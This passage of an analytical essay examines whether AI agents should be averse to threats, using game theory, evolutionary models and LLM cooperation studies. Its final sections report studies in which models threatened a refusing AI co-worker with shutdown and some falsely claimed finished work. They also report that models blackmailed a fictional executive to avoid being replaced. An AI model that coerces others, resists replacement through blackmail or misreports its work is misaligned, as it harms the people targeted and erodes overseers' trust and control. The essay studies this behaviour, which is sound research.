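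For someone choosing an AI agent, whether an agent can be disposed to retaliate matters more than whether retaliation is rational. Another of Parfit's cases, adapted from Schelling, suggests that it can. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees that threats no longer work on him and has reason to leave. The man became disposed to act insanely without having to believe that insane acts are rational. Training might likewise produce an agent that carries out threats without first convincing it that doing so is rational. Gauthier's limit on apocalyptic threats would then offer little protection to anyone dealing with that agent.

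Both philosophers' arguments depend on other people being able to see the disposition. Gauthier assumes that his farmer is bad at deceiving people and that the neighbour is good at judging sincerity. Parfit grants this for the sake of argument, but points out that it would be better still to appear to have a useful disposition without having it. If nobody can tell that an owner is bound to retaliate, the owner suffers the harm of retaliating without having deterred anyone.

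The desert island example also shows that an agent can refuse to make threats without yielding to them. If its rival knows that it ignores threats, the rival loses 2 by threatening it and gains nothing. Ignoring threats is risky, because in the basic game a target that refuses loses 10 if the rival follows through, while one that yields loses 4. If every ignored threat leads to punishment, ignoring threats is better than yielding only if it reduces the number of threats the agent receives by more than 60 per cent. Such a reduction is plausible if the rival can see that the agent ignores threats, but not if the rival makes its threats automatically.

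### Anger and blushing

People seem to solve some of these commitment problems without philosophy. The economist Robert Frank's *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987) models how tastes might develop because they bind people to actions that will later seem unattractive. A blush can give away a lie, but people who are known to blush have an advantage where others need to trust them. Frank's later book applied the idea to emotions in general. According to Collins's summary, *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (2012), guilt can stop people from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger makes them punish cheats even when they lose more than they gain by doing so.

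This theory supports both sides of the argument about threats. It favours an agent with a temper, because anger makes retaliation credible. But it also suggests that an agent might benefit from being visibly unable to extort, just as a person can benefit from blushing because it makes their honesty credible.

An experiment on the ultimatum game supports the part about anger. In this game one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, proposers saw a film clip of the responder's angry or neutral face together with a written threat. The experimenters considered the threat less credible when the responder demanded 70 per cent of the money than when the responder demanded an equal split. Faced with the 70 per cent demand, proposers offered more if the face was angry, evidently because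 the expression made rejection seem more likely.

But anger can also lead people to give up money when doing so influences nobody. *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* reports that 60–70 per cent of responders reject unfair offers in the standard game. Between 30 and 40 per cent still did so when only they lost money and the proposer kept theirs. The rate was similar when responders could not communicate their anger to the proposer. People cannot easily switch off a real disposition to punish when it stops being useful, which is also why others can rely on it.

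*Credible Threats* (2025) uses anger and frustration to explain why people carry out threats. Schelling and others had largely assumed that people could commit to doing so. Whether such motives make sense for a rational agent is more contentious. *Emotions as strategic signals* interprets Frank as relying on a version of Gauthier's "constrained maximization", roughly the idea that rational agents keep advantageous agreements even when they could gain by breaking them, and describes the criticism of that idea as devastating. A developer can train an agent to retaliate without relying on this theory, but the agent's principal will still bear the losses from its retaliation.

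Those costs can be large. According to Prospect's *Virtue is a grace*, Frank's book opens with some of the Hatfields massacring some of the McCoys in revenge, which led to revenge on the killers.

### Would rivals offer it worse deals?

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, has considered a similar worry about spite. A rival is more likely to comply with an AI's demands if it believes the AI is willing to bear large costs in a conflict, so spite can work as a commitment device. An aligned AI that seems less spiteful may therefore get worse offers from misaligned competitors. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because rivals may not know what shaped the AI's preferences or may have made their commitments without regard to how spiteful it is. They also expect work on spite to matter most where alignment has failed,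 and the worry about worse offers applies only to aligned AIs.

Deterrence depends on what the rival believes, so an aversion does not weaken deterrence if the rival never learns about it. If *r* is 0.9 and the rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the owner has a blanket aversion, it puts the chance of retaliation at 81 per cent and leaves the goods alone. If the rival has already committed itself to seizing the goods whatever happens, no disposition could have deterred it, and an owner that does not retaliate at least saves 2.

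But the reply does not address the gains an agent gives up by not extorting others. If B would yield to a threat nine times in ten, A loses 3.4 by not threatening, even if B does not know why A made no threat. Removing spite does not directly cause this loss, because the AI can still threaten.

An aversion to threats may also be easier to notice than an absence of spite, because threats are visible acts. Suppose that an agent without the aversion has an independent one-in-five chance of making a threat in each dealing, and that the rival again starts by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the owner has a blanket aversion. After six dealings without a threat, the rival should raise that estimate to about 30 per cent and lower its estimate of the chance of retaliation to 63 per cent. This is just below the threshold, so the owner's record of making no threats has made theft profitable. A rival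 that knows the aversion is targeted has no reason to lower its estimate of retaliation, because it expects such an owner to leave harmless counterparts alone and still retaliate against a thief.

A public announcement would have the same effect faster. If a developer states that its agents never threaten or retaliate, rivals have that information and can choose their commitments accordingly. The point about failed alignment also doesn't help a shopper or firm whose agent works as intended, because they bear whatever the agent loses.

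Macé and colleagues want AI agents to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, but to deter it and not because they enjoy the harm. In principle, they write, developers might want "updateless" punishment policies, under which an agent does roughly what it would have been best to commit to before it knew whether anyone would offend. This is close to the view that Gauthier gave up, and Macé and colleagues expect such policies to be difficult to train. Human revenge may be a poor model, because a review they cite found that people fit the punishment to the offence more than to its deterrent effect, and take revenge even on partners they will never meet again.

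### What the agent saves

An agent that does not threaten avoids the losses from failed threats, which matters most if it would have misjudged its targets. Suppose A thinks B will yield with probability 0.6 when the true probability is 0.2. A expects to gain 1.6 from a committed threat but would lose 0.8 on average, so a disposition that stops A from threatening makes it better off.

Punishment can also provoke retaliation. Hopfensitz and Reuben, in *The Importance of Emotions for the Effectiveness of Social Punishment*, found that anger leads people to punish free riders but also leads the punished to retaliate, so people lose more by enforcing cooperation. They found that punishment worked as a deterrent only when emotions such as guilt also subdued the wish to retaliate. In the basic game, suppose B retaliates against punishment half the time, and A loses a further 4 when it does. A then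 loses 4 on average by carrying out a threat, instead of 2, and gains from making the threat only if B yields more than half the time. Punishing an agent trained to feel nothing like guilt might lead to especially large losses.

The other saving comes from partners that do not need to protect themselves. Suppose B expects A to find an occasion for a threat in one dealing out of ten, and would yield nine times in ten. B then expects to lose 0.46 per dealing, and A expects to gain 0.34. If B can protect itself completely for 0.3, perhaps by keeping backups or paying a third party to hold the goods, it will do so, and A will gain nothing from its readiness to threaten. If protection costs 1, B will go without it but will want terms better by 0.46 before dealing with A. That is more than the 0.34 A expects to gain, because some of B's expected loss comes from punishments that benefit nobody.

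In both cases A would do better if B knew that A would not threaten, as long as B can take its business elsewhere. Frank's blusher has the same advantage. If B has no alternative and cannot protect itself, A keeps the 0.34, and refusing to threaten costs it money. Experiments would have to show how often real agents meet each kind of counterpart, and competition among many agents adds further pressures.

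An agent with a blanket aversion has reason both to publicize it and to hide it. The agent wants its trading partners to know that it will never threaten them, but it does not want potential thieves to know that it will never retaliate, and the same counterpart may be both a trading partner and a potential thief. An agent with a targeted aversion and a credible commitment to retaliate can disclose both to everyone.

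## Would the disposition survive among many competing systems?

Whether agents that refuse to threaten become common depends on which agents people copy over time. The refusal can therefore spread even if it loses an owner money in one dealing, or die out even if it serves the owner well. A company that sees a rival's agent earning more may switch to that kind, and each switch changes the mix of agents that everyone else deals with. Evolutionary game theory studies this process, usually assuming that a type's share of the population grows while it earns more than average and shrinks while it earns less.

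### Threateners, yielders and resisters

Suppose a large population contains three types of agent. Threateners make a committed threat whenever they can, and yield when another agent threatens them. Yielders never threaten and always yield. Resisters never threaten and always refuse. Any two agents play the basic game twice, once in each role, so each has a chance to threaten the other. The table shows what the agent in each row earns across both games.

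| | Against a threatener | Against a yielder | Against a resister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatener | 0 | +4 | −2 |
| Yielder | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Resister | −10 | 0 | 0 |

Two threateners take 4 from each other and end up level. If the shares of the three types are *t*, *y* and *r*, threateners earn 4*y* − 2*r* on average, yielders −4*t* and resisters −10*t*. The three shares add up to 1, so the lead of threateners over yielders is

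4*y* − 2*r* + 4*t* = 4(1 − *r*) − 2*r* = 4 − 6*r*.

Threateners therefore do better than yielders as long as resisters make up less than 2/3 of the population. This is the same threshold as before, since a threat is worth making when more than a third of its targets yield.

Resisters could keep the number of threateners low, but they earn 6*t* less than yielders, so they do worse as long as anyone threatens them. Each refusal makes threatening less profitable, which helps everyone who might be a target, but only the resister takes the loss. Resistance is therefore a public good and tends to be undersupplied.

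Even a large majority of resisters may not last. With 70 per cent resisters, 25 per cent yielders and 5 per cent threateners, yielders lose 0.2 per pairing, threateners 0.4 and resisters 0.5. Threateners do worse than yielders but slightly better than the average loss of 0.42, so their share grows slightly. The resisters' share falls below 2/3, after which threateners do best and take over. A lone yielder among threateners would lose 4 per pairing and a lone resister 10, so neither type can spread again.

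If there are no threateners, yielders and resisters do equally well, so nothing keeps the resisters' share above 2/3. Developers might even remove the trait because it never seems to do anything.

The population's average payoff is −12*tr*, because only meetings between threateners and resisters destroy anything. A population of only threateners does as well as one with none, if we again ignore what agents spend on protecting themselves.

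### When threateners can see who resists

If threateners recognise resisters and leave them alone, resisters earn 0 while yielders still lose 4*t*, so resisters do better than yielders. But their resistance no longer protects anyone else. Threateners waste nothing on threats that would fail, so they outdo yielders however many resisters there are. Once the yielders are gone, threateners can take only from one another, and they earn the same as resisters. Any waste in those exchanges would leave threateners worse off than resisters.

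With imperfect recognition, resisting does better than yielding only if threateners spare the resister more than 60 per cent of the time, the threshold from the previous section. At exactly 60 per cent, resisters have to make up 5/6 of the population, instead of 2/3, to stop threateners from outdoing yielders. Better recognition therefore gives an individual more reason to resist, but its resistance then helps its neighbours less.

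It also favours resisting more strongly than it favours refraining from threats. An agent that visibly resists but also makes threats is as safe as any other resister, and it takes 4 from everyone who still yields. The aversion to threatening stops being a disadvantage only when almost nobody yields, because then almost nobody can be threatened profitably.

### Refusing to deal with threateners

So far the agents have had nothing to offer one another. Suppose that any two of them can also trade, which is worth 3 to each, and that agents refuse to deal with anyone they recognise as a threatener. Let *d* be the chance that a counterpart recognises a threatener in time (how it might do so is a separate problem). In a population of yielders, everyone earns 3 per pairing. A rare threatener earns 3 + 4 when its counterpart fails to recognise it and nothing otherwise, or

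7(1 − *d*)

on average. This is below 3 when *d* exceeds 4/7, or about 57 per cent, and threateners then cannot spread. The more valuable the trade, the less detection is needed. If it is worth 12 to each side, the threshold falls to 25 per cent, and if it is worth only 1 it rises to 80 per cent.

The calculation assumes that an agent can escape a threat by refusing to deal with the threatener. That is true of a shopper's agent, which can leave a dishonest shop, but not of a firm facing a threat to attack its servers. If a recognised threatener loses the trade but can still make its threat, it earns 4 + 3(1 − *d*), which is always more than 3. With trade worth 12, a boycott would still work against such a threatener, provided *d* exceeds 1/3.

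But valuable trade also makes a boycott harder to sustain. When trade is worth 3, dealing with a known threatener brings 3 − 4 = −1, so refusing is in each agent's own interest. When trade is worth 12, dealing brings 12 − 4 = 8 and refusing brings nothing. The public-good problem then returns, because each agent would prefer to leave the refusing to others.

A boycott also needs enough participants. Suppose threateners earn 3 from trading with each of their own kind, and *d* is 80 per cent. Threateners become rarer if they start below a third of the population and take over if they start above it. Perfect detection raises that threshold only to one half. It is therefore much easier to keep threateners out of a market whose agents already refuse to deal with them than to reform a market full of threateners.

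### Extortion in repeated games

The best-known theory about the survival of extortion uses a different game, the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the other player gains 3. Both earn 2 points per round if they always cooperate and nothing if they always defect, but in any single round each does better by defecting.

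In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player in a repeated game can force the other into an unequal share of the gains. Repeated games were already known to have many equilibria in which one side gets more (*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*). Press and Dyson's new result was a class of simple strategies that never earn less than the opponent, whatever the opponent does. The following example uses a formula from *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012). A player who cooperates gives up 1 point and the other player receives 3. The extortioner always defects after the other player has defected, and cooperates with probability 0.6 after the other has cooperated. If the other player cooperates in a fraction *x* of the rounds, the extortioner cooperates in 0.6*x* of them. The extortioner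 then earns an average of 3*x* − 0.6*x* = 2.4*x* per round, while the other player earns 1.8*x* − *x* = 0.8*x*. The extortioner always earns three times as much, and the other player's best option is to cooperate every time and earn 0.8 per round.

Such strategies usually fail in a population because they do badly against each other. Two of these extortioners end up defecting forever and earn only the payoff for mutual defection. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) describes a related strategy that fixes its opponent's score at 2, under the standard payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. It wins every match against "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats a move that went well and changes one that went badly, by about 2.46 to 2. But two players who both fix scores this way earn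 only 2 each, while two players of win-stay, lose-shift earn 3 each. In the paper's simulations, the score-fixing strategy died out whatever its initial share.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that selection favours generous strategies over extortionate ones. A generous player cooperates with cooperators, punishes defection only mildly, and accepts a lower score than an opponent who defects. Among the strategies that Press and Dyson described, generous ones can displace any that do not sustain full cooperation, in any population of more than two. When Stewart and Plotkin allowed all strategies based only on the previous round, simulated populations spent over 100 times longer near the most robust generous strategies than expected by chance, except when the populations were very small.

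These results concern something milder than a threat. The extortioner punishes its partner by withholding cooperation, which leaves the partner no worse off than if they had never met. By the baseline used here, that is a hard bargain rather than a threat, unless the partner was entitled to the cooperation. An agent averse to all threats could therefore play either the extortionate or the generous strategy.

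The difference also explains why extortioners fail here while threateners succeeded in the population model. A newcomer that always cooperates earns 0.8 from each extortioner, while extortioners earn nothing from one another, so the newcomer can spread. A yielder among threateners loses 4 per pairing and cannot leave. The instability of extortion in repeated games is therefore weak evidence that agents able to inflict real damage would die out.

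Extortion can survive under some conditions even in the repeated game. Hilbe and colleagues found that it persists in very small populations (up to about ten, with their payoffs), where lowering a rival's payoff helps almost as much as raising one's own. It can also persist when relative success is rewarded directly, judging by the title of one experiment, *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*. A developer could create these conditions by accident by ranking agents on how far they beat their opponents rather than on what they earn.

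Extortion also does well between two separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, because extortioners on the same side never meet each other. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, the population that adapted more slowly learned to extort the faster one and took over 90 per cent of the gains on average. The faster side kept adjusting to the terms it faced, and the slower side had time to benefit. If the same holds for AI agents, a dominant platform that rarely changes its agents might extort merchants whose agents learn every day.

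Adami and Hintze considered extortionists that recognise one another by a tag, cooperate among themselves and exploit everyone else. In one example, such a group drives out unconditional defectors once it exceeds 20 per cent of the population. They expect the advantage to be short-lived, because others can copy the tag or learn to recognise the group. But the tag might be difficult to copy if it were a cryptographic signature from the agents' developer.

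The results of extortion against people are less settled. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, matched participants with extortionate or generous opponents. The extortioners outscored each person they played but earned less than the generous strategies did, because people refused to cooperate fully even though this cost them money. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and participants knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate players then earned more than mutual cooperation would have paid. People who deal with AI agents will often know it, so the second result may better indicate how much resistance those agents would meet.

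### Aversions that others can or cannot see

Economists have studied more generally how the visibility of preferences affects which ones survive. In the indirect evolutionary approach, preferences determine how an agent acts, but its material payoffs determine whether it spreads. An aversion to threats fits this approach because it guides the agent's behaviour, while customers look at what the agent earns. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) analyses games between randomly matched pairs of players. If the players can see each other's preferences, any stable outcome must be efficient. If they cannot, any stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own action, and every strict equilibrium, in which any such change makes the player worse off, is stable.

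In the population model, threatening others and yielding to their threats is a strict equilibrium, so the result for invisible preferences is consistent with the takeover by threateners. Making preferences visible gives limited help. A successful threat in the basic game just transfers the prize, so efficiency rules out such threats only if they also waste something.

Suppose the target of each successful threat loses an extra 1 to disruption, so two threateners each lose 1 when they meet. Now add a few newcomers that threaten by default but spare anyone they recognise as one of their own. They do as well as everyone else against threateners and avoid the loss when they recognise each other, so they can spread even if that seldom happens. This makes it less surprising that, as Dekel and colleagues show, an inefficient strict equilibrium may stop being stable with any observability, however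 slight.

Their result, however, concerns a signal that may be rare but fully reveals the other player's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, shows that if the signal is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium remains stable no matter how often players receive it. Occasional conclusive inspections could therefore help non-threatening agents more than constant weak hints, such as a friendly tone.

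The newcomers in this example are not very reassuring, because they threaten strangers until the strangers turn out to be harmless. An agent with a targeted aversion spares strangers until they have threatened somebody, but among threateners it does worse than an ordinary threatener. If it recognises half of the threateners it meets and takes 4 from each of those, it gains 2 on average and loses 5 to their threats. It ends up at −3, compared with −1 for an ordinary threatener. The version of the disposition that spreads most easily from a small start therefore protects strangers least.

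### Populations of language-model strategies

The theory leaves open which strategies AI agents would use. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. They collected 25 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and prompt style, which ChatGPT-4o then turned into code. The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds.

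With the default prompt, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies beat cooperative ones head to head, earning 2.09 per round to their 1.55, but lost the larger competition, as in Adami and Hintze's example. Cooperative strategies earned 3.00 per round when they played each other, while aggressive ones earned only 1.81.

The researchers then simulated populations of 12 players. In each step, one player copied itself and replaced another player chosen at random. Players that had earned more were more likely to copy themselves. This continued until only one attitude was left. The next table gives the percentage of 100 runs that ended with an entirely aggressive population. In the "refined" condition, the model criticised and rewrote its own strategy. With noise, each intended move had a 10 per cent chance of turning into its opposite.

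| Model and prompt | 4 of 12 aggressive at start | Same, with noise | 8 of 12 aggressive at start | Same, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if attitude made no difference | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4o, default | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| ChatGPT-4o, refined | 19 | 28 | 49 | 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refined | 16 | 37 | 50 | 60 |

Without noise, aggression was usually a disadvantage. The exception was ChatGPT-4o with its default prompt and an aggressive majority at the start, where aggressive populations took over about as often as chance would predict. Among aggressive players, the model's aggressive strategies earned more than its cooperative ones (1.81 against 1.55), so a cooperative minority had trouble spreading. This resembles the tipping point in the trading example.

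Willis and colleagues suggest that noise helps aggressive strategies because a deliberate defection can pass for an accident. The table also fits a simpler explanation, which is that noise made the three attitudes' payoffs more alike and so moved most of the results toward chance. With 100 runs per condition, the 37 per cent for Claude's refined prompt is not clearly different from the 33 per cent expected by chance.

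*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, is less encouraging. Three newer but small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) wrote "collective" or "selfish" strategies for three games in which a group shares a resource or pays for a common benefit. In a simulated population of 512 users, each user compared their earnings with a random peer's and tended to copy the peer's model and attitude if the peer had earned more.

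When the games had 64 players, selfish users ended up as 81 to 91 per cent of the population, and total payoffs were only 4 to 23 per cent of the way from the worst possible to the best. With four players per game, collective users kept 40 per cent of the population in the public goods game and 56 per cent in the game about a renewable resource, and total payoffs were far better. In the third game, where the group needs a minimum number of contributors, only 18 per cent remained collective.

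These small groups differ from the small populations in which extortion thrives. The population had 512 members in both conditions, and only the number of players in each game changed. In a group of four, several collective strategies may be placed together by chance and do very well. A group of 64 almost always includes selfish players. The agents were also anonymous and saw only how many others had cooperated, so they could not single out an offender to avoid or punish. The trading example depends on agents recognizing each other, which was impossible in this study.

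Neither study measured threats. The "aggressive" and "selfish" strategies defect, free-ride or take too much, but no player can announce a penalty and commit to it. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about threats. They show that the models' more ruthless strategies sometimes spread, and that recognition and the starting mix may determine whether they do.

### Who does the selecting?

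Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects competition to favour selfish AI in general. Natural selection operates wherever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. The biologist Richard Lewontin formulated these conditions without reference to genes, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all of them. He expects companies and armies to copy the most effective agents, which will often be the least scrupulous.

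"Selfish" behaviour here means any behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whatever its motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, even describes AIs as behaving selfishly when they help people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors.

Hendrycks's argument about constraints bears most directly on threats. Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will do better whenever breaking the law unnoticed would be useful. An aversion to threats is a similar constraint. But an extra option is sure to help only if nobody reacts to the agent having it. In the trading example, the agent that can threaten earns less than the one that cannot when *d* exceeds 4/7. Hendrycks's reasoning is strongest where counterparts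 cannot tell which kind of agent they are dealing with or have no alternative partner.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, raise a broader objection. They accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but so does dog breeding, which has produced many meek and obedient animals. Selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind. When people with foresight decide which individuals reproduce, the outcome depends on what those people want. AI systems are so far domesticated in this sense, because developers decide which models to build, release and withdraw, and will presumably try to weed out those that show signs of selfishness or deceit. (Training involves selection too, which may not favour what the developer intends.)

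Hendrycks could reply that a clever system would hide its selfishness from its developers. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system trying to do this must already be selfish, so the reply does not explain how selection made it selfish. For natural selection to produce this deception, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and responding. Boudry and Friederich see no compelling reason to expect that.

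They also point out that domesticated does not mean safe, since some breeders want fighting dogs and an army may want lethal AI. This matters for threats because the victim is usually not the agent's buyer. Owners who would get rid of a dog that bit them may pay extra for one that frightens strangers. Selection by customers should therefore work well against agents that mistreat their users, but less well against agents that extort money from other people for their users.

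A developer has somewhat broader interests than any one customer, since the target of a threat may be a customer too. In the basic game, when targets yield nine times in ten, each threat gains its user 3.4 and loses the target 4.6. If a fraction *m* of targets use agents from the same developer, its customers as a whole gain 3.4 − 4.6*m*, which is negative once *m* exceeds about 74 per cent. If targets yield only half the time, the user gains 1 and the target loses 7, so the developer's customers lose overall once *m* exceeds 1/7. A large developer therefore has a commercial reason to build agents that don't threaten, especially where targets often resist. A small developer selling to customers who want to bargain hard may have the opposite incentive.

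Boudry and Friederich do not think competition between companies has to produce selfish AI, but they agree with Hendrycks that blind selection could take over if AI systems had "gone feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money. Even then, selection might not be blind, because systems that understood their situation might plan their own development. But no developer would be weighing one customer's gain against another's loss, and an aversion to threats would survive only where it benefited the agents that had it.

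## How often do today's AI systems threaten others?

The population models in the previous section start with some agents that threaten whenever they can. Only experiments can show how closely real AI systems resemble those agents, and there is little evidence so far. It consists mainly of one benchmark built to measure threats, an older set of blackmail experiments, some simulated wars and an incident in which an agent attacked a real person's reputation. The most informative threats are those an agent makes when told only to finish a task, because they show something about its own disposition rather than its obedience to a user who ordered the threat.

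### A co-worker who always refuses

Brazilek, Chaudhary, Lu and Tidmarsh (2026), of the research group Compassion in Machine Learning (CaML), designed Manager Coercion Bench to measure how far a model will go when another model refuses to do a job. The tested model works at a business analytics company and needs another AI worker, Atlas, to do a simple task, such as writing up meeting notes or tidying a data file. Only Atlas can do the task, and Atlas will be decommissioned if it fails. Atlas politely declines every time. The tested model, which has no instructions to apply pressure, can then send Atlas another message or report the task as complete or failed.

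Each message to Atlas is labelled for pressure on a nine-step scale, from mild moves such as reframing the request to threatening Atlas's existence. In the default set-up, the tested model chooses the label itself and is Atlas's peer, with no stated authority over it. CaML ran each of six models through ten office tasks three times, for a total of 30 conversations per model in each set-up, of at most 12 turns each.

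The six models were Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows how often they threatened Atlas's existence.

| Set-up | Models | Conversations with such a threat | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer, default | Two from Anthropic | 1 of 60 | 2% |
| Peer, default | Four from other developers | 89 of 120 | 74% |
| Peer, scale hidden from the model | Four from other developers | 109 of 240 | 45% |
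| Manager, scale hidden from the model | Four from other developers | 166 of 240 | 69% |

The gap between the two groups is far too large to be due to chance. The Claude models usually stopped at about the third step, and their single threat came in a later replication run. Even so, 60 conversations are too few to show that a model never threatens, and one threat in 60 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 9 per cent.

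The four other models reached the top of the scale in different ways. CaML reports that GPT-5.2 went from moderate pressure to threats within four turns, while Grok and Gemini escalated steadily. DeepSeek threatened Atlas with shutdown in nearly every conversation, but when the conversation continued, it often returned to polite requests. Counting only the worst message in each conversation doesn't distinguish these patterns, although a counterpart would probably prefer to deal with the model that backs down.

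Describing the tested model as Atlas's manager made threats more common in all ten tasks. It had this effect on every non-Anthropic model except Gemini, which already threatened Atlas in most conversations.

### Reading the results

Some of these messages may not be threats by the definition used here, because Atlas faces decommissioning if it fails, whatever the tested model says. A peer who writes "they will shut you down if you don't do this" may just be passing on a fact, which Schelling would call a warning. Writing "do this or I will have you shut down" is a threat, provided the peer's complaint would affect whether Atlas is shut down. Both messages could get the top score on a scale that measures pressure.

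The rise from 45 per cent among peers to 69 per cent among managers may partly reflect a greater ability to threaten as well as greater willingness, because a manager can plausibly have a subordinate shut down and a peer often can't. The higher figure is still the relevant one for a developer choosing which agents to put in charge of others, because the job will give them that power.

The scenario may also have suggested the idea of making threats to the models. In a comment on the study, Anthony Ozerov asked whether CaML had tried a version in which neither the story nor the scale mentions a threat to Atlas's existence. The table answers this only in part, because the story still includes the decommissioning when the scale is hidden. Among peers, 74 per cent of conversations included a threat to Atlas's existence when the model could see the scale, and 45 per cent did when it could not.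 With 30 runs per model in each set-up, the 240 conversations must combine two set-ups, so other differences may have contributed to the gap. But the gap is what one would expect if the scale, which lists nine kinds of pressure, partly serves to suggest options to the models.

CaML ran two controls. In one, Atlas had a legitimate scheduling reason for refusing, and in the other, the brief told the tested model not to coerce. CaML concludes that neither Atlas's reason for refusing nor the set-up forced the models to threaten. The set-up could still have encouraged them to. Someone who would never have thought of threatening a colleague might do so after reading a list that ends in threats, and would still stop if told to.

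The split by developer also needs caution. Claude Haiku 4.5 played Atlas, except in a variation that tested how Grok and Gemini treat related models, so both Anthropic models were always dealing with an Anthropic model. If models recognise related models and treat them more gently, this would explain part of the gap. Two models are also a small sample of one developer's work. CaML has since added newer models, including Fable 5 and Opus 5, to its public leaderboard, so the figures for these six describe an earlier generation.

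Atlas never gives in, so the benchmark measures how often models threaten but not whether threats work. It also measures what models do after repeated failure, which is unusual. If one request in 200 meets a refusal this stubborn, and nothing else provokes threats, a model that threatens in 74 per cent of such cases would do so in about 4 of every 1,000 requests. Longer conversations also give a model more chances to threaten. A model with a one-in-ten chance of making a threat in each message would make at least one in 72 per cent of conversations where it sent 12 messages, but in only 19 per cent of those where it sent two. Rates from tests of different lengths therefore can't be compared directly.

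The advantage of having Atlas always refuse in the same way is that every model faces the same provocation. If the models had chosen their own partners, or if Atlas had sometimes yielded, a model's low count of threats might only mean that it asked more persuasively. But a fixed refusal cannot test whether a model would stop at a partial concession, or hold back from threatening a counterpart that can retaliate. Atlas also works for the same company as the tested model, whereas the agents in a negotiation usually have different principals.

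The tested model loses nothing by making a threat in this scenario. In the basic game, A loses 2 by punishing a refusal, but here nobody has to carry out a threat, so an agent with no aversion to threatening should try it if there is any chance it will work. The benchmark is therefore good at detecting agents with no aversion but poor at measuring how strong an aversion is. The Claude models were willing to go without a tidied data file, but an aversion that works like a fixed internal penalty could pass this test and still give way when the prize is larger. Ozerov also liked CaML's suggestion of giving the tested model a tool to wipe Atlas, which would show whether a model that threatens is bluffing.

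The models that threatened Atlas could simply have reported that the task had failed. Having that option greatly reduced lying but did not reduce coercion. Only Grok and Gemini ever falsely claimed to have finished the work. Each did so in at least 20 of 30 conversations when it had no way to report failure, but when it had one, Gemini did so once in 30 conversations and Grok never did. Developers who give their agents a way to report failure therefore can't count on it to stop threats, even if it stops most lies.

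### Blackmail in a fictional company

An earlier set of experiments had higher stakes and removed the alternatives. In 2025 Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers the role of Alex, an AI agent that reads a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. The emails show that the company is about to replace the model and that the executive responsible, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair. In the main version, the instructions also tell the model to serve American interests, a goal the company has decided to abandon, but nobody tells it to blackmail anyone.

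Anthropic ran each version 100 times per model. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in blackmail for some of the models.

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goal | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 |
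| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 |

When the researchers removed both the replacement and the conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone, so the models evidently do not exploit every secret they find. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 blackmailed in most runs when they had an assigned goal to defend, but hardly ever without one. A company that tells its agent to pursue some objective above all else may therefore get threats it never requested, and Anthropic advises caution about such instructions.

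Prohibiting the behaviour helped less than one might expect. Anthropic added instructions not to jeopardise human safety and not to use personal affairs as leverage. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed the executive in 37 per cent of runs, down from 96 per cent. (Developers have since reduced blackmail through training, which is a different matter from adding a sentence to the prompt.)

Critics usually object that the scenario is contrived, and Anthropic concedes much of this. The researchers wrote the emails so that blackmail looked like the only way to avoid the shutdown. Colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, the chief executive was out of reach, and anyone who might take over from Kyle agreed with him. The prompt also put the affair and the shutdown close together, which may have suggested that the models were supposed to connect them. Anthropic compares this to Chekhov's gun,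 the rule that a gun shown early in a play must go off later. It also says that current models generally prefer ethical means when any are available.

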